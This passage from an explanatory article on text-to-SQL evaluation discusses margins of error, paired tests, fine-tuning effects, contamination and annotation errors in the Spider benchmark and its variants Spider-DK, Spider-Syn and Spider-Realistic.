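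This is about half the 48 points that RAT-SQL with GAP lost on the edited questions in 2021, though the 2021 figure was measured by exact match. On the questions that test the problem, a strong model from 2025 still gets wrong about one in four of those it would otherwise get right, so a gap of 11 points can make the problem look smaller than it is.

### How much could be chance

A score on a few hundred questions is an estimate of how a model would do on many more questions of the same kind. If a model's accuracy is p and the test has n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is

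1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

OmniSQL-7B scores 76% on the 535 questions of Spider-DK, which gives a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 535), or about 3.6 points either way. For a score of 81% on Spider's 1,034 development questions, the margin is about 2.4 points. The true margins are somewhat wider because the questions are not fully independent. Spider often has two questions for the same gold query, and a model that gets one wrong will probably get the other wrong too.

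The margin of error for a difference between two scores is even larger, but researchers can reduce it by comparing each original question with its rewritten version. For example, a hypothetical model might answer 430 of the 535 original questions correctly and 406 of the Spider-DK versions, a gap of 24 questions, or 4.5 points. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a margin of 4.9 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

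The pairs contain more information. Let b be the number of questions that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right. Then

gap = (b − c) / n, with a margin of 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

If 34 answers go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the gap is still 4.5 points, but the margin of error falls to 2.4. If the edits had no overall effect, each of the 44 changed answers would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split as uneven as 34 to 10 would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

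The paired test is better because most questions are easy or hard for the model in both versions. These questions add noise to each total but cancel out within a pair. The unedited half of Spider-DK is an extreme case, since a model that always gives the same answer to the same input gets the same result on each of those 270 questions in both versions. Researchers can also use the test to compare two models by counting the questions that only one of them gets right.

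Margins in published tables often leave out the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of questions. SQLoom's 88.7% on Spider has a margin of 0.3 points, calculated from three training runs. This margin measures how much the score varies with the randomness of training. The uncertainty from having only 1,034 questions is about 1.9 points.

### What fine-tuning changes

The *OmniSQL* team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on several mixtures of data to measure what each part contributed. For the second row of this table, they used the original questions and gold queries from Spider and BIRD. For the third, they used a language model to add step-by-step reasoning to each pair, and for the fourth they also added the synthetic questions.

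| Training data | Spider dev, TS | Spider-Syn, TS | Spider test, EX | Spider-DK, EX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 73.4 | 63.1 | 82.2 | 67.5 |
| Spider and BIRD | 76.9 | 65.9 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| The same, with reasoning | 80.3 | 70.0 | 86.6 | 72.0 |
| All data (OmniSQL-7B) | 81.2 | 69.7 | 87.9 | 76.1 |

Training on the original data raised the Spider development score by 3.5 points and lowered the Spider-DK score by 1.7. The drop may come from the metric rather than from the model having learned Spider's patterns and lost general knowledge. The score on Spider's test set, which has no added knowledge questions, fell by almost as much. Both falling scores use EX, while both rising scores use TS. Fine-tuning may have mainly removed wrong queries that had passed EX by luck, which would lower EX without lowering TS. The drop on Spider-DK is also only nine questions, well within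 the margin of error.

Adding reasoning to the same Spider training questions raised the Spider-DK score to 72.0%, so training on Spider does not by itself prevent a model from answering Spider-DK questions. The OmniSQL team notes that writing out the reasoning also corrected some wrong labels, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The larger OmniSQL models did worse on Spider-DK than the models they were fine-tuned from. With greedy decoding, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 76.1%, down from 78.3% before fine-tuning, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 72.9%, down from 73.6%. The team attributes the drop to Spider-DK's dependence on common-sense knowledge, which the original models had acquired from their much broader training data. They suggest adding synthetic questions that require such knowledge.

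This is plausible, but the losses amount to only about twelve and four questions. With majority voting, the 32-billion-parameter version is 0.5 points below its starting model and the 14-billion-parameter version is 3.0 points below. The explanation also has to fit the smallest model, which gained 8.6 points on Spider-DK after being trained on the same data. That model may have had less knowledge to lose and more SQL to learn.

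The synthetic data may also have taught the models a different convention about output columns. The OmniSQL team thought that real users usually ask for one specific item, so they constrained the synthetic queries to reflect this. For the most common kind of edited question in Spider-DK, the correct query usually returns two columns for a single "name". A model that has learned to return few columns would lose points there without having forgotten any facts. Separate scores for the five kinds of knowledge would help test this, but the team published only the total.

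Familiarity with Spider can also raise a model's scores. In *RingSQL*, Sterbentz, Cushing and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on 5,000-question samples from several sources and tested them on six benchmarks. The models trained on Spider did especially well on Spider and its variants, but training on RingSQL's synthetic questions gave the best average, 69.8%, compared with 68.5% for training on either Spider or BIRD. A good score on Spider-DK can therefore reflect knowledge of how Spider's annotators write questions and queries, as well as the knowledge the set is meant to test.

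### Whether the gap has closed

*SQLoom* makes the strongest claim that models have overcome these tests. Its model loses at most 0.6 points on Spider-Syn, Spider-Realistic and Spider-DK. In the same experiments, systems that call GPT-4 several times per question lose 8.9 points on Spider-Syn.

The loss of 0.6 points on Spider-DK is too small to interpret. It is measured against the whole development set, and results from the 2021 parsers show that the 535 original questions can be about 4 points easier or harder than that set for a particular model. At this level of accuracy, the Spider-DK score alone has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The Spider-Syn result is more convincing because all 1,034 questions have their originals in the development set, and it is also very unusual. Progress-SQL, which has 7 billion parameters to SQLoom's 1.7 billion, has a similar score on Spider but loses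 10.5 points of EX on Spider-Syn.

SQLoom's training on nearly correct queries may explain the difference, but so may its prompt. In its last stage, the method adds three similar solved questions about the same database to the prompt. The paper does not say where these examples come from at test time. If they came from Spider's development set, the closest match to a Spider-Syn question would often be the original version of that question, and the model could succeed by copying its correct query.

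The results on Spider's test set give some evidence against this. Many Spider questions have a second version with the same gold query, so examples from the test set would have given away many answers. Adding the examples raised scores by only 0.7 to 2.1 points, depending on difficulty. The researchers could settle the question by reporting results on the three variants without the examples.

Most other recent systems still show a gap. SERL-SQL, a family of models that run queries and revise them after seeing the results, was trained only on BIRD's training data. The 14-billion-parameter version scores 89.92% on Spider's test set and 81.68% on Spider-DK. The 8.2-point difference is only a rough measure of the gap, because Spider-DK is drawn from Spider's development set, which has different questions and databases from the test set. Liu and colleagues do not report a score on the development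 set, which would allow a closer comparison.

Before writing a query, SERL-SQL searches the database for stored values close in meaning to words in the question, and uses them to choose the relevant columns. When Liu and colleagues removed the whole step that selects tables, columns and values, accuracy fell by 5.5 points on Spider's test set and by 9.7 on Spider-DK. The larger drop on Spider-DK makes sense, since over a quarter of its edited questions use a synonym for a stored value, such as "American" for "USA". Removing the feedback that the model received from executed queries during training lowered accuracy less, by 2.6 points on Spider's test set and 3.0 on Spider-DK.

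### What years of public use do to a score

Spider's development questions have been public since 2018 and the three variants for more than five years, so a language model may have trained on any of them. If it has memorised only the originals, the gap will be too large. If it has also memorised the variants, the gap may vanish even though the model is no better at handling new synonyms. This makes a shrinking gap harder to interpret on an old challenge set than on a new one.

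Researchers can also fit their methods to a test without training on it. Zhang and colleagues chose some of Progress-SQL's settings by trying them on development data, which is a normal use of such data. But the Spider variants share the development set's databases and most of its gold queries, so settings that suit the development set will tend to suit the variants too. Similarly, after a disappointing result on Spider-DK, the OmniSQL team proposed adding common-sense questions to its training data. This may well produce a better model, but Spider-DK would then be a weaker test of that model because its results had influenced the training.

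Repeated use of a benchmark also favours lucky results. Suppose researchers test 20 methods on Spider-DK, all with a true accuracy of 76%. If their errors were independent, the best score would be about 3.5 points too high on average. In practice the methods answer the same questions and make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it is still a reason to distrust a new record that beats the old one by a point.

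New questions would solve most of these problems. Someone could rewrite Spider's questions with fresh synonyms and compare a model's scores on them with its scores on Spider-Syn. A model that had learned to handle synonyms should score about the same on both, while one that had adapted to Spider-Syn should score lower on the new questions.

### Wrong labels and changed rankings

All these comparisons assume that the gold queries are right. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked that assumption for two newer benchmarks. An AI agent ran its own queries on the database to examine each item and wrote a report, and SQL experts then judged every item it had flagged. They found errors in 52.8% of the 498 distinct items in a selection from BIRD's development set, and in 62.8% of the 121 items with public gold queries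 in Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0.

One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most students in grades 1 to 12, but the gold query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. In a Spider 2.0 item about the weather near a point, the gold query swaps latitude and longitude. The error rates also include questions with more than one reasonable interpretation, so they don't mean that more than half of the gold queries are wrong.

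To measure the effect on rankings, the researchers corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD items, changing questions as well as queries where necessary, and tested 16 systems on the sample before and after the corrections. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and some systems moved up or down nine places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

They compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The order of the systems on the uncorrected sample agreed well with their order on the full development set (0.85), so the sample was reasonably representative. The order before the corrections agreed only weakly with the order after them (0.32). With 100 items, each answer is worth a full point, so systems with similar scores can easily swap places, but a rise of 19 points is much harder to explain by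 chance.

### How many of Spider's labels are wrong?

Jin and colleagues did not examine the original Spider, but others have, and their estimates of how many gold queries are wrong vary widely. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) reports five wrong gold queries covering seven questions, or 0.7% of the development set. *R³* (2024), which presents a system of several cooperating language models, attributes 30.5% of 151 examined failures to wrong gold queries, which amounts to 4.5% of the development set.

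The highest estimate comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GBV-SQL*. Their system, which translates each query back into plain language to check it against the question, scored 79.6% on the development set. They found flaws in 183 of the items it failed and 62 of those it passed, about 24% of the whole set. Without the flawed items, it scored 96.5%.

Much of the variation comes from what counts as a flaw. The count of seven includes only wrong gold queries, while the 245 also includes unclear questions and faulty data, such as stray spaces in a database of flights. The counts also depend on which items researchers check. A review of only a model's failures will miss wrong gold queries that the model happened to reproduce. It will also raise the model's corrected score almost automatically, because every item it removes was a failure. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem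 by also removing flawed items that their system had passed.

The SQLoom researchers found 378 flawed annotations in Spider's training data. The most common case, with 163 annotations, was a correct prediction rejected by a comparison of results. The logic of the gold query contradicted the question in only 31. The researchers corrected all 378 for training but kept the official labels for testing, so the corrections do not directly raise the model's score. Training on the corrected data, which also included schema descriptions, improved results on the official sets by 1.2 and 1.4 points.

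### Errors that the rewritten questions inherit

Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic reuse Spider's gold queries, including the wrong ones. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking* gives the example "Find all airlines that have at least 10 flights." The gold query asks for more than ten:

`... GROUP BY t1.airline HAVING count(*) > 10`

The correct condition is `>= 10`. Suppose that a challenge set replaces "airlines" with "carriers" but keeps this gold query, and that the test database includes an airline with exactly ten flights. The table shows the results for several pairs of answers. A loss of 1 means the model really got worse when the wording changed, and −1 means it got better.

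| Answer to the original | Answer to the rewording | Marked | Measured loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `>= 10` | `>= 10` | wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| `>= 10` | wrong table | wrong, wrong | 0 | 1 |
| `>= 10` | `> 10` | wrong, right | −1 | 1 |
| `> 10` | `>= 10` | right, wrong | 1 | −1 |

In the first row, the model answers both questions correctly but gets no credit for either, so both scores are too low and the gap is unaffected. In the second, the wrong gold query hides a real failure on the rewritten question, because the model got no credit for the original either. If a share e of the items have wrong gold queries and the model never reproduces those errors, both scores are multiplied by 1 − e, and so is the gap. A true gap of 10 points would appear as about 9.6 if 4.5% of the labels were wrong, and as 7.6 if 24% were.

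The last row may be a sign of memorisation. A model that writes `> 10` for "at least 10" has either made a mistake or learned the benchmark's wrong answer. If it writes `>= 10` as soon as the wording changes, the second explanation becomes more likely. The benchmark would then mark the model's correct answer to the reworded question as wrong. Researchers could use known errors of this kind to look for contamination, because a model is unlikely to reproduce them consistently unless it was trained on them.

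Errors introduced during rewriting make the gap too large, because the model loses points for them only on the altered version. Correcting the gold queries would not remove this problem, so someone has to check both questions in each pair. A random sample of pairs is best, because checking only the failures would miss pairs where a wrong label happened to match a wrong answer.

The flaws in Spider also affect what its highest scores mean. SQLoom gets about 117 development questions wrong, fewer than the 183 flawed items on which GBV-SQL failed, so SQLoom must have given the expected answer to at least 66 of those items. Some of the 66 were probably vague questions, and SQLoom had learned from training on Spider which interpretation the annotators preferred. GBV-SQL had no such training, and its lower score partly reflects different guesses about what the annotators wanted.
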